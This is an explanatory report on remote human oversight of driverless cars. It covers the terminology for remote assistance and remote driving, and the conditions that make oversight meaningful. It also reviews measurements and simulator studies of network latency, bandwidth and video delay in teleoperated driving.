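# Human oversight of driverless vehicles from a distance: video links, simulated scenes and their limits

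## What it means to oversee a driverless car from a distance

A driverless car carries passengers or goods on public roads with nobody at the wheel. An automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drives the vehicle within set conditions, steers, brakes and tracks other traffic. People still take part, but from desks that may be across town or overseas. They answer questions that the software cannot settle, they can tell a car to stop or set off again, and in some fleets they can drive it. They receive information about the road and send instructions back over a mobile network. Engineers call this work remote operation or teleoperation, and the person who does it a remote operator. People disagree about how far a remote operator can oversee the car, and part of the disagreement is about terminology.

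### A single request for help

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff. All seven answered by letter, including Aurora (2026), a developer of driverless trucks. Motional, a robotaxi developer, gave the clearest account of one request.

A car moving slowly through a pickup area comes across an unusual arrangement of traffic controls. The ADS detects that it cannot resolve the scene, stops the car safely and sends the remote centre a request with data about the surroundings and a proposed plan. A staff member looks at the screen and either approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get past a blocked stretch instead of waiting for it to clear. The ADS checks the surroundings again just before it acts on the reply, and if something has entered the path, the car stays put even if the staff member approved the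 move. If nobody can resolve the problem remotely, the car remains stopped and Motional may send a crew.

Other companies do this somewhat differently. At Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, the ADS keeps driving while a request is open and usually resolves the problem before anyone replies. The questions can be narrow. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response*, a car approaches a construction site with oddly placed cones, and a human has to confirm which lane they close. Waymo also described a case in which a remote worker suggested a route and the car held back because a cyclist was about to ride into the suggested path.

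Senator Markey's office noted that every company claimed its system would ignore dangerous advice, but said that a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on the claim.

Most of the vocabulary for remote oversight comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. Its central concept is the "dynamic driving task", the real-time work of steering, controlling speed, noticing and reacting to things, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include choosing a destination. An automated driving system (ADS) can do this work only inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its developers designed it.

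When a trip cannot continue, the car tries to reach a minimal risk condition. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems*, quote the J3016 standard's description of this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. J3016 sorts automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and from Level 4 upward the ADS must be able to reach this state without human help. Some risk remains if the car has stopped in a live motorway lane, and someone should then move it.

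### Watching, advising, driving

J3016 defines two of the remote roles. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle whose ADS has met a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can go on. The help is event-driven, and the ADS keeps driving throughout. In remote driving, a person performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time: steering, braking, accelerating, changing gear. (Under J3016 a "remote" driver may even sit inside the car, so long as it is not in the driver's seat. Most other documents put the person outside.)

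Many researchers list remote monitoring, which means watching a vehicle's data or pictures without influencing its motion, as a third role. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) leave it out, arguing that nobody can monitor effectively without knowing what to look for and what to react to. They treat monitoring as part of assisting or driving. They also describe a 2025 proposal by Wolf and others for a category called remote intervention, in which a person overrides the ADS without steering: releasing a stopped car so that it can set off, ordering a safe stop, switching the ADS off or sounding the horn.

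To separate assistance from driving, Shi and colleagues look at where the vehicle's software uses the human's input. Driving software works in stages:

- **Sense:** it locates the car, detects and classifies the objects around it, and predicts where they will go.
- **Plan:** it chooses a behaviour such as waiting or overtaking, then a path, then a speed along that path.
- **Act:** it turns the plan into movements of the steering, throttle and brakes.

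A remote person's input is remote assistance if it enters at Sense or Plan, and remote driving if it enters at Act, whatever equipment the person uses. Shi and colleagues give the example of a car that detects something on the road that may be an obstacle or a shadow, while the remote person sits at a steering wheel with pedals. If the person "drives" straight on, the software can take this as information that the object is harmless and do the driving itself, which makes the input remote assistance.

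*Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) places the known techniques along the same chain. In direct control, the most basic, wheel and pedal signals go straight to the vehicle. Shared control adds an onboard controller that can overrule those signals to prevent a collision. In trajectory guidance, the person specifies a path and the speeds along it, and the vehicle follows them. The survey classes all three as remote driving. Waypoint guidance can look much the same on the screen, since the person clicks a series of points on a camera image or a map. It counts as assistance, however, because the vehicle plans its own movement along the points and may deviate from them. Choosing among paths computed by the software is also assistance.

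A technique called perception modification is also assistance by any of the definitions above. The remote person receives the car's object list (its record of what it has detected, with each object's type, position, size and speed) and sees it as a 3D scene with video laid over it. If a detection is false, or the object is harmless, the person draws an outline around it, and the car then treats that patch of road as free. Companies present the car's onboard check as the safeguard against bad advice, but that check is weakest when the person has told the ADS to disregard something its sensors picked up. Shi and colleagues accept that such input can compromise the car's ability to avoid a collision, and they hold that continuous remote monitoring is then mandatory.

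### Why the names are still disputed

Sources differ on how to classify the act of stopping a car by pressing a button at a remote desk. Majstorović and colleagues count it as monitoring, with a footnote to allow for the button. The 2025 proposal classifies it as remote intervention. The January 2026 draft of *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the California DMV, the state's motor vehicle regulator, gives the task of prompting a minimal risk condition to the remote assistant. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes immediate safety-critical interventions from remote assistance. Shi and colleagues give deactivating a defective vehicle as an example of assistance, although by their own test a stop signal sent directly to the brakes would have to count as driving.

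Other terms are also used inconsistently. "Remote management" covers driving, monitoring and assistance in a 2024 paper that three governments submitted to a UN working party, while Bogdoll and colleagues use it only for work unrelated to driving, such as dispatching. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News's *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Two months earlier WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, had complained about the proposed text. The text mentioned remote functions 19 times but defined only one of them, "remote termination", according to *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a notice on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. The site's entry on the UN working group's plans, *ADS IWG*, lists remote assistance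 among the subjects that the original regulations leave out.

Whether a remote worker is called a "driver" or an "assistant" matters because it affects who is responsible for safety. The industry says that an assistant gives advice while the automated driving system (ADS) drives, so safety rests with the ADS. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, thinks "driver" and "assistant" are the wrong categories. His *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* proposes six roles instead: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, incident responder, standby and maintainer. The most important distinction for oversight is between the supervisor, who must notice trouble and step in without being asked, and the decision-maker, who answers when the system sends a question. Koopman argues that the decision-maker is also responsible for safety, because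 a wrong answer can cause a crash if it changes what the car does, and there is no point in seeking an answer that changes nothing.

Bogdoll and colleagues had encountered the same difficulty from the technical side. J3016 counts recognizing objects as part of the dynamic driving task, all of which the ADS is supposed to perform. A person who tells the car what an object is is therefore doing part of the driving, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the standard has no clear place for this.

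The companies reply that the car evaluates the advice and can reject it. That works for some kinds of advice, such as a path that leads into a lorry the ADS has detected. It is much less clear how the ADS could catch a wrong answer about the colour of a traffic light when it sent the question because it could not determine the colour. Koopman seems to be right on this narrow point, but that does not mean the person who answered was driving.

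A remote decision-maker, unlike a supervisor, may see little of a journey. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff do not continuously monitor any vehicle and respond only to requests, which makes them decision-makers in Koopman's sense. If the software makes a mistake without registering uncertainty, it sends no request and no remote worker checks the car. Koopman's *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) suggests that in many robotaxi incidents, the car did not detect that it needed help.

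### What the remote person needs to know, and how researchers measure it

When a request comes in, a remote operator must acquire what psychologists call situation awareness. The American engineer Mica Endsley described it in the 1980s as having three levels. At the first, perception, the operator sees the cones, the parked lorry and the worker in a yellow vest. At the second, comprehension, the operator understands that the cones close the left lane and that the worker is directing traffic. At the third, projection, the operator foresees that the worker is about to wave the oncoming cars through. A driver in the car builds this awareness continuously over the trip, while a remote assistant has to build it from scratch, starting with a stationary picture of a street they may never have seen.

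Experiments on remote operation mostly use a few standard measures. To measure situation awareness, researchers freeze a simulated scene, blank the screen and ask what was there and what was going to happen. The NASA-TLX, a questionnaire NASA developed for pilots and other operators, combines ratings of mental demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and similar factors into a workload score. The System Usability Scale (SUS) converts answers to ten statements about a system into a score from 0 to 100. Only the frozen-scene method tests what a person knows, since someone can find a display pleasant and undemanding and still miss a pedestrian.

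Designers can show a remote overseer the road through camera video or a simulated reconstruction. The vehicle compresses the video and streams it to the overseer's desk. Software draws the reconstruction from sensor data, detected objects and maps, often with plain boxes or stock figures in place of real cars and people. Waymo's staff have live feeds from the exterior cameras, which they can rewind, and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. Video can arrive late, blurred or not at all, and a reconstruction can be missing something even when it arrives promptly and looks sharp.

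### Three conditions for meaningful oversight

A person can oversee a driverless car from a distance only if they can see what matters, act in time, and judge independently of the system they are overseeing. Someone may have a screen, a job title and a stop button without meeting these conditions.

A remote operator needs to see the details that matter to the decision, and a good picture doesn't guarantee that. To tell whether a man at the roadside is waving the car on or waving to a friend, the operator has to see his hand, but the rest of the scene could be quite crude. Nobody can list all the important details in advance, because they depend on the decision and the cars send requests when something unusual has come up.

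A remote worker's response involves two delays that public discussion often confuses. Latency is the time data takes to travel. Waymo puts its median one-way latency between vehicle and remote worker at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. Answer time runs from the car's request to the arrival of the reply, so it includes the time the human spends reading and thinking. Waymo gives it only as "a matter of seconds". Thinking can take up most of the answer time. Koopman says ten seconds may be enough for a driver who is mentally ready on an empty highway, but estimates 45 seconds to a minute when a lot is going wrong at once, and expects it to be harder still for someone remote. At 50 km/h a car covers about 140 metres in ten seconds and over 600 in 45. A remote person who takes that long will not prevent a collision, and the companies' designs leave collision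 avoidance to the ADS. Once the car has stopped somewhere harmless, a 45-second delay does little more than make the passenger wait.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook. Shi and colleagues list several ways for the human and vehicle to share perception. The two may perceive the surroundings independently, or the human may rely on the objects the vehicle has detected. Their framework treats both as legitimate forms of remote assistance, and they are, but independent perception provides much better oversight. Suppose the ADS fails to detect a child at a crossing. The object list then contains no child, a scene drawn only from that list shows an empty crossing, and the remote person, looking carefully, approves the plan to proceed. This is a common-cause error, one fault that defeats two checks because both depend on the same input. Camera video gives the human a chance to catch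 the error, but glare or dirt on a lens can blind both the human and the ADS.

Showing people what the car has perceived is still useful. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gives its remote staff a tool that displays what the ADS detects, including sounds, and its planned actions. Without such a tool, it would often be hard to tell why the car had stopped. A reconstructed scene can also be sent as a short list of objects rather than a steady stream of images, so it may get through a poor connection when video does not. However, a person who relies on the reconstruction to act in time may lose an independent view of the scene.

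## Calculations and network measurements of delay and bandwidth

After a remote driver turns the steering wheel, the car takes time to respond, and the picture showing that response takes time to reach the driver.

### Where the time goes

Each delay is the sum of smaller delays along the path from the car's camera to the operator and back. The camera exposes a frame and sends it to the onboard computer, which compresses it. A modem then transmits the data over the uplink, the mobile connection from the vehicle to the network. The operator's computer decompresses the frame, and the monitor shows it at its next refresh. The operator then has to notice something and react. The resulting command travels back over the downlink, and software and motors in the car move the steering or brakes.

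Glass-to-glass latency is the delay from the camera lens to the operator's screen. Motion-to-motion latency is the delay from the operator's hand movement to the car's response. Neither includes human reaction time. A published latency may cover one of these, both, or only the network delay between the car and the operator, so two correct figures for the same car can differ tenfold.

The simplest way to measure glass-to-glass latency is to film a running clock beside a monitor showing the vehicle camera's view of it, then compare the two readings. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) used this method with a converted Kia Soul in Luxembourg City. The readings differed by an average of 202 milliseconds (ms) over a commercial 5G network, with peaks above 300 ms. A command and its acknowledgement took only 47 ms round trip. The method is crude because the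 clock's last digits blur, and the researchers put its accuracy at about 50 ms.

*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) describes a better measurement setup that the same laboratory built next. The researchers fixed one gyroscope to the operator's steering wheel and another to the car's, wired each to a small computer, and used GPS signals to keep the two computers' clocks synchronized. The first gyroscope records when the operator's wheel starts to turn, and the second records when the car's wheel follows. When the car's wheel moves, the car's computer lights an LED in front of the camera, and a light sensor stuck to the operator's monitor detects when the LED appears on the screen. The delay between the two wheel movements is the motion-to-motion latency, and the delay between the LED lighting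 up and appearing on the screen is the glass-to-glass latency. Their sum is the time between the operator's movement and when the operator sees its effect.

To find the instrument's own error, the researchers put both gyroscopes on one wheel and held the light sensor against the LED, so that the true delay was almost zero. The instrument still measured about 4 ms.

In a car park in Luxembourg City the median total was 498 ms over commercial 5G and 516 ms over 4G. On 5G the average divided up roughly as follows:

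| Stage | Delay |
|---|---|
| Camera | 120 ms |
| Preparing and compressing the frame | 39 ms |
| Network, vehicle to operator | 15 ms |
| Decoding | 10 ms |
| Monitor | 8 ms |
| Reading the operator's wheel and processing the command | 25 ms |
| Network, operator to vehicle | 10 ms |
| Steering controller and motors | 270 ms |

The network accounted for 25 ms of the roughly 500 ms delay, so a perfect connection would hardly have reduced it, whereas a faster camera and better steering motors would have. The two largest figures are the least certain, because they are what remained after Provost and colleagues subtracted everything they could time directly. The steering figure also comes from one research car with add-on controls, which was standing still because the gyroscopes were connected by cables. An earlier version of the instrument, which timed a magnet on the wheel as it passed a fixed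 sensor, gave nearly 800 ms for the motion-to-motion part alone, while the new one gave a little over 300 ms. Latency figures from different groups may therefore differ partly because of how they were measured.

### How far a car travels during the delay

The distance a car travels during a delay equals its speed multiplied by the delay. At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second, so it travels about 4.2 metres during a delay of 300 ms and about 6.9 metres during one of 500 ms.

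The delay to use in the formula depends on what is being calculated. The picture lags by only the glass-to-glass delay. With the 190 ms that the Luxembourg group measured on 5G, a remote driver at 50 km/h sees the road from 2.6 metres behind the car's real position. If a child steps out, every delay until the car responds counts. The picture arrives after 190 ms, the driver needs perhaps a second to react, and the car responds about 310 ms later (assuming that the brakes are as slow as the steering was). By then the car has travelled about 21 metres without starting to slow down. A driver on board with the same reaction time and instant brakes would have travelled 14 metres before slowing. For oncoming traffic the speeds add, so two cars approaching each other at 50 km/h each close almost 14 metres in half a second.

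The usual limits for acceptable delay come from the 5G Automotive Association (5GAA), an industry body of car makers and telecommunications companies. 5GAA's *Tele-operated Driving* (2021) gives about 120 ms as a typical requirement for remote driving at 50 km/h. This is the round-trip delay, including the network and the equipment at each end. For remote assistance, which it calls indirect control, it gives 300 ms as an example at 10 km/h. Nobody reacts within 120 ms, so these figures exclude the operator's reaction time. The vehicle travels about 1.7 metres during the first delay and 0.8 metres during the second.

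5GAA's *C-V2X Use Cases and Service Level Requirements Volume II* (2021) sets separate one-way delay targets for remote driving. Data from the vehicle should arrive within 100 ms, and commands to the vehicle within 20 ms. The reliability targets are 99% for the video and 99.999% for the commands, which allows one late or lost command in 100,000.

The Luxembourg car needed about four times the 120 ms. Testouri and colleagues also found that the steering sometimes lagged by as much as 750 ms. They considered their system safe below 20 km/h.

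### A stopped car waiting for an answer

Remote assistance needs a different calculation. A car that has stopped and sent a request covers no distance while it waits, so the calculation uses the speeds of other road users instead. If the answer takes five seconds, a car approaching at 40 km/h covers about 56 metres in that time, and a pedestrian at an ordinary walking pace covers seven, enough to cross two lanes. A gap in traffic that existed when the stopped car sent its request may be gone when the permission arrives.

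The network accounts for very little of this. At 250 ms each way, the median that Waymo gives for its staff abroad, the data spends half a second travelling, and the approaching car covers less than six metres in that time. It covers the other 50 while a person reads the screen, thinks and clicks. Moving the staff from another continent to the next street would save at most half a second, and a clearer display or a better-framed question might well save more.

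Whether five seconds is too long depends on what the operator is asked. An answer about which lane a row of cones closes will still be right in ten minutes, but an answer about whether the way is clear to pull out is out of date almost at once. Live video helps with the second question because the operator can keep watching until the click, so the answer misses only what changes during the last glance, the click and the trip over the network. With a still picture attached to the request, the answer misses anything that changes during the full five seconds. The car has to check for such changes itself just before it moves.

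Amador, Aramrattana and Vinel (2022), in *A Survey on Remote Operation of Road Vehicles*, concluded that widely available older networks could support remote assistance even at high latency, because the vehicle needs only a solution or a permission. The inference is reasonable, but the remote-assistance studies they found did not specify a network technology, and all but one relied on simulation.

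### How much data the operator's view needs

Uncompressed video needs too much bandwidth. A full-HD camera that takes 30 frames a second, with 24 bits for each pixel, produces about 1.5 gigabits a second, and a car needs several cameras. 5GAA assumes four, one for each side, with the video from each compressed to about 8 megabits a second (Mbit/s). The other large stream comes from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points.

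| Data | Direction | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four compressed HD cameras | to operator | 32 Mbit/s |
| Four cameras at the lower quality used in a European trial | to operator | 4.5 Mbit/s |
| One 64-beam lidar, complete | to operator | 277 Mbit/s |
| The same lidar, thinned out on a half-metre grid | to operator | 51 Mbit/s |
| Object list with 50 objects | to operator | 4 Mbit/s |
| Steering and pedal commands, 50 a second | to vehicle | 0.4 Mbit/s |
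| A path of 100 points | to vehicle | 0.025 Mbit/s |

Nearly all the data travels from the vehicle to the remote operator, but mobile networks provide more capacity in the opposite direction. Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, measured the networks of the three large American carriers while driving around Minneapolis. Average downlink rates ranged from 263 to 570 Mbit/s, while uplink rates were 47 Mbit/s for AT&T, 72 for Verizon and 78 for T-Mobile. Four cameras and one complete lidar would need 309 Mbit/s, about four times the highest uplink rate.

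The imbalance is deliberate, because phone users download far more than they upload. In most 5G bands the mast and the devices share one set of frequencies and take turns transmitting in slots that typically last half a millisecond. Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues (2023), in *Support of Teleoperated Driving with 5G Networks*, simulated the two most common slot patterns, which both reserve about a fifth of the slots for the uplink. For a single vehicle sending 32 Mbit/s, the network needed 60 megahertz of spectrum to deliver 99% of the video packets within 100 ms. When the slots were divided evenly between uplink and downlink, 30 megahertz was enough. Operators could change the pattern, but that would take capacity from their paying phone customers.

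The alternative is to send less data. In the same simulation, 30 megahertz was enough even with the common patterns when the four cameras together sent 14 Mbit/s or less. But heavy compression removes detail, starting with small things such as a waving hand at the roadside.

### Measurements on real networks

The Minneapolis study is the most thorough test of the 5GAA targets on commercial networks. Over about six months, Fezeu and colleagues drove some 70 laps of three city loops, each four to six kilometres long. They had recorded camera and lidar data on an earlier trip. During the laps, they sent this data over 5G, mostly T-Mobile's, to a cloud server in the same area. They timed each frame from when the car's computer created it until the receiving computer had decoded it.

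With the front camera alone and each frame compressed separately, 29% of frames missed the 100 ms target. H.265, which compresses video by storing mainly the changes between frames, cut this to 0.5%. With three cameras merged into one picture, the share rose to 13% with a simple streaming protocol and 3.6% with WebRTC, a video-call technology that adjusts the data rate to the network. Lidar data was far too slow, taking a median of two seconds to arrive even when thinned out on a half-metre grid, and about six seconds in full.

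Commands had lower delays, with a median of 17 ms, but about 36% of them exceeded the 20 ms target. 5GAA wants no more than one in 100,000 to exceed it.

The researchers concluded that one camera is feasible most of the time but that the slowest frames remain a safety concern. That seems right, and an average can hide the 0.5% of frames that arrive late. At 30 frames a second, there would be about 530 late frames an hour, which would bother nobody if they were scattered singly but would make almost 18 seconds of late video if they came in one run. The timing also left out the camera and the monitor. In Luxembourg those two took nearly 130 ms between them, so with similar equipment no frame would have reached the operator's eyes within 100 ms.

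*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) compared 5G with ITS-G5, a relative of Wi-Fi that links vehicles to roadside radio units, at the MASA Living Lab, a test area in Modena, Italy, that includes public streets. A car driving laps at about 30 km/h sent every video packet over both systems at once. The ITS-G5 copy arrived first 96.7% of the time, with typical one-way latencies of 2 to 3 ms, compared with 18 to 20 ms for 5G. ITS-G5 delivered close to 100% of packets within range of the roadside units, but the connection dropped where buildings blocked the line of sight. 5G covered the whole route but delivered packets less consistently, with the rate falling to about 90% at complicated junctions and in narrow streets.

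Cauchi and colleagues recommend using 5G everywhere and adding ITS-G5 at the most dangerous spots. Choosing the faster radio cuts the delay in the picture by perhaps a tenth, because their camera, compression and display alone took 150 to 160 ms in a separate laboratory test. They put the total delay at 162 to 178 ms and call remote driving feasible on that basis. However, this total exceeds the 100 to 150 ms that their introduction gives as the usual target, and it excludes the time the command takes to reach the car and the time the car takes to respond. The laboratory test also used a different video format from the road test.

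Krecht, Budai and colleagues (2023) report the lowest total delay, from a Hungarian test, in *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles*. A driver controlled a car from about 150 kilometres away, between Zalaegerszeg and Győr, using a screen that showed a camera feed, a lidar view and the positions of obstacles. The network round trip averaged about 30 ms, and the total with software and actuators was about 120 ms, which is what 5GAA asks for. They considered this good enough for urban speeds, but they do not say how they measured it or whether the 120 ms includes the camera and the screen. The result is hard to reconcile with the one from Luxembourg, where the steering alone took more than twice as long, though the Hungarian car may have had much better actuators. The test also used a private 5G campus network, which a robotaxi fleet in ordinary traffic would not have.

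### Why variable delay is worse than steady delay

Engineers can plan around a steady delay of 200 ms by setting a speed limit that allows for it, or by adding a predictive display, which estimates how the scene looks now from the delayed picture. If the delay keeps changing, the operator cannot tell how old the picture is, and the display's estimate may be wrong. Software can even out the variation by holding back the faster frames, but then every frame is as late as the slow ones.

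It is less clear whether variation in delay also makes driving harder for people. Amador and colleagues cite one experiment in which irregular delay was harder to cope with than constant delay and another that found no difference. Variable delay is a problem either way, because its peaks can be far above the average. In older tests covered by the survey, one network averaged 121 ms and peaked at 1.3 seconds, and another averaged 100 to 200 ms with peaks around 1.5 seconds.

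The Minneapolis measurements show how such peaks come about. As a car moves, the network hands it over from one mast to the next, and during a handover the average network delay of a video frame rose from 48 to 89 ms. When the car turned corners, it sometimes switched to a new mast and back again within 15 seconds, and handovers in quick succession were more disruptive than single ones. Delays grew even longer when the uplink slowed down for a while, because the camera kept producing frames and they queued up in the car, each delaying the next. In one stretch with three cameras, the delay climbed from 0.1 to 4 seconds and stayed high for more than half a minute. At 30 km/h, a car travels 33 metres during a 4-second delay.

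WebRTC is supposed to prevent such queues by lowering its data rate, but in one recorded case it took about ten seconds to react to a sudden drop in bandwidth. The connections in Minneapolis and Modena tended to get worse at corners and junctions, where a remote driver most needs an up-to-date picture.

Subscribing to more than one mobile network operator helps reduce delay. In one example from Fezeu and colleagues, switching between T-Mobile and Verizon kept frame delay under 100 ms except when capacity fell abruptly. A study in Cairo cited by Amador and colleagues estimated that switching could keep latency under 100 ms 91% of the time, compared with 71% for the best single operator.

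### What the trials leave out

Most trials put one vehicle on a network with little congestion. Cauchi and colleagues acknowledge that few people in Italy use the 5G spectrum yet. When the Minneapolis team had two vehicles upload lidar data at once, each got about half the capacity and the median delay more than doubled.

Lucas-Estañ and colleagues simulated a six-lane motorway. With one remotely driven vehicle per kilometre in each lane, all sending 32 Mbit/s, only a network with 100 megahertz and evenly divided slots met the 100 ms target. With two per kilometre in each lane, even that network delivered barely more than half the packets in time. 5GAA's planning figure of ten vehicles per square kilometre lies between the two cases. When the vehicles cut their video to 4.5 Mbit/s, the network could serve the higher density, though the common slot patterns needed at least 80 megahertz. A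 fleet's cars are most likely to need help at the same time when something has blocked a road, and people stuck in the same jam will also be using the mobile network.

The signal weakens with distance from the mast, so the modem has to add more error protection and each packet takes up more slots. In the simulation, a vehicle on a 30-megahertz network missed the reliability target once it was more than 551 metres from the mast. With 50 megahertz, the limit was 787 metres. Testing on a short loop near a good mast would not show this effect.

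**Distance to the operator.** In Luxembourg the operator sat in a building next to the car park, and in Minneapolis the server was in the same area as the car. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a distance of 8,000 kilometres adds at least 40 ms each way, and more in practice because cables do not run straight. Ordinary internet routing can be a problem even within one country. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues found that the radio link delivered a command in about 2 ms, but the internet connection to the control centre took 50 ms for the slowest one in 100,000. As a result, no 5G setting could meet the 20 ms target at 99.999% reliability. They recommend moving the servers to the edge of the mobile network, close to the vehicles, but this shortens the route only if the operator is also nearby.

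The 5G map of Modena has gaps where the signal was too poor to record. 5GAA requires a vehicle to detect when the link fails and bring itself to a minimal risk condition. But a car that stops without a signal cannot request help, so somebody has to drive out to it. In work summarised by Amador and colleagues, researchers who measured mobile coverage along German roads proposed allowing remote driving only on a list of approved roads. The fleet would measure the connection on each road in advance and during every trip.

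## Driving experiments with delayed and degraded video

Network measurements show how old a remote driver's picture is. To find out how old it can be before the driving suffers, researchers have mostly used driving simulators. They delay the picture or the commands by a set amount, or compress the video harder, and record how people steer, brake and cope. The delay that comes up most often is 300 ms.

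### The 300 ms mark

The usual source for the figure is a simulator experiment that Stefan Neumeier and others at a technical university in Ingolstadt, Germany, published in 2019. Neumeier's doctoral dissertation, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios* (2023), describes the experiment in full.

Twenty-eight people with driving licences sat in a gaming seat with a steering wheel, pedals and three monitors. They drove a course around pylons, a winding road and a parking manoeuvre, each at three levels of delay. The researchers added 0, 150 or 300 ms in each direction, so the round trip grew by 0, 300 or 600 ms. The simulator contributed another 67 ms of its own. The median results were as follows:

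| Measure | No added delay | 300 ms round trip | 600 ms round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pylons: average speed | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Pylons: largest steering angle | 24° | 28° | 35° |
| Winding road: average speed | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Parking: average speed | 4.3 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 4.0 km/h |
| Workload score (NASA-TLX) | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |

With 300 ms of added delay, people drove around the pylons more slowly and turned the steering wheel further, and on the winding road they braked much harder. Their position in the lane became significantly less steady only at 600 ms. None of the delays significantly affected parking. Neumeier concluded that a round-trip delay below 300 ms is good enough for skilled and trained operators, and called the results "first tendencies".

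This experiment provides too little evidence for the threshold. Between no added delay and 600 ms, the researchers tested only one constant delay, 300 ms, so they could not have found the point at which driving gets worse. The participants were ordinary drivers, so the statement about trained operators is an extrapolation. The researchers measured steering, speed and lane position, but not whether participants would have stopped for a pedestrian.

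The number's meaning has also changed as other researchers have cited it. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) summarize the experiment as finding 150 ms largely harmless and 300 ms clearly harmful. Those are one-way delays, so anyone who compares them with a round-trip measurement will set the limit at half of what Neumeier tested.

Bodell and Gulliksson (2016) had reached a similar figure three years earlier in their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, *Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicle With 360° Camera Feedback*. They found that delays above 300 ms caused difficulties, while a high frame rate mattered less. They built a simulated Volvo truck with a top speed of 30 km/h and had a group of people drive it on a track marked with cones. The truck drove itself until it met an obstacle and stopped. The operator then steered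 around the obstacle, handed control back, and at the end of the course reversed the truck into a narrow space.

The agreement is weak confirmation, because the thesis's abstract does not say whether its 300 ms is one-way or round-trip, and the truck was moving slowly across empty asphalt. At its top speed, the truck would have covered 2.5 metres in 300 ms.

### Other attempts to find a limit

Lim, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested seven delays from 0 to 900 ms in *Communication Delay Thresholds for Effective Teleoperation in a Mobility System*. Twenty drivers steered a simulated car through a double lane change between cones, five times at each delay. The simulator delayed only the steering and pedal commands and showed the result immediately, so each figure is the total added delay.

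With delays of up to 300 ms, the drivers stayed as close to the ideal line as they did with no delay, but they took longer, averaging 6.6 seconds instead of 5.4. At 400 ms the average error was somewhat larger, though not significantly different from the error at any shorter delay. It was clearly larger at 500 ms, and at 900 ms it was almost four times the error without delay. Lim and colleagues set the limit at 300 ms, which is sensible for anyone who wants a margin, although the first definite harm in their statistics appears at 500 ms.

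Oddly, drivers sped up when the delay was 900 ms, finishing the course in 3.4 seconds. Lim and colleagues think they had given up on controlling the car and just wanted to reach the end. The number of cones hit understates how badly they drove, because some cars had left the track and had no cones left to hit.

In the Swedish study *Operating in the Unknown*, Jernberg and Andersson (2025) tested whether drivers notice delay. In three simulator experiments, 114 people drove through a town and along a faster country road with total delays between 74 and 289 ms. A child ran out from behind a bus, and other cars pulled out in front of them. The researchers told only 26 participants about the delay. Of the other 88, three mentioned it, two of them competitive sim racers. The rest blamed stiff brakes or their own tiredness, or thought they had learned the route. A few said the lap with the longest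 delay had been their best.

Jernberg and Andersson then had 18 people in a Stockholm laboratory drive a real vehicle on a test track 36 kilometres away, with round-trip delays of 155, 295 and 495 ms. Most noticed a change at 495 ms, and one person noticed nothing at all. The researchers consider delays of up to 289 ms manageable after a short period of learning. However, much of their evidence comes from people's accounts of their own driving, and a delay lengthens the stopping distance whether or not the driver notices it. They also note that the earlier literature has no agreed limit. Some researchers report harm from 170 ms, others accept 500 ms for simple tasks at low speed, and all seem to agree that continuous driving is impossible above 700 ms.

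The delay that drivers can tolerate depends on their speed and the bends in the road, and they can slow down to cope with a longer delay or sharper bends. A single limit may therefore be the wrong thing to look for.

### Why steering can fail suddenly

In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) replaced the remote human driver with a computer program. The program received compressed video from one forward camera on a simulated car, found the lane markings, calculated the centre of the lane and sent back steering and speed commands. Its target speed was 30 km/h, and its settings stayed the same whatever the delay. The researchers ran it 30 times under each of six conditions, on routes with straights, right-angle turns and long curves.

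| Added to the video (one-way) | Added to the commands (one-way) | Measured video delay | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 ms | 62 ms | 100% |
| 75 ms | 0 ms | 136 ms | 93% |
| 150 ms | 0 ms | 211 ms | 50% |
| 225 ms | 0 ms | 287 ms | 37% |
| 150 ms | 75 ms | 211 ms | 30% |
| 225 ms | 100 ms | 287 ms | 10% |

The biggest drop comes between the second row and the third. At 30 km/h, a car travels only about 60 centimetres in the extra 75 milliseconds, yet nearly half of the runs were lost. The distance travelled grows in proportion to the delay, so it cannot explain a drop like this. Khalil and Kwon place the collapse between 150 and 225 ms, but by their own figures half the runs had already failed at 150 ms of added delay.

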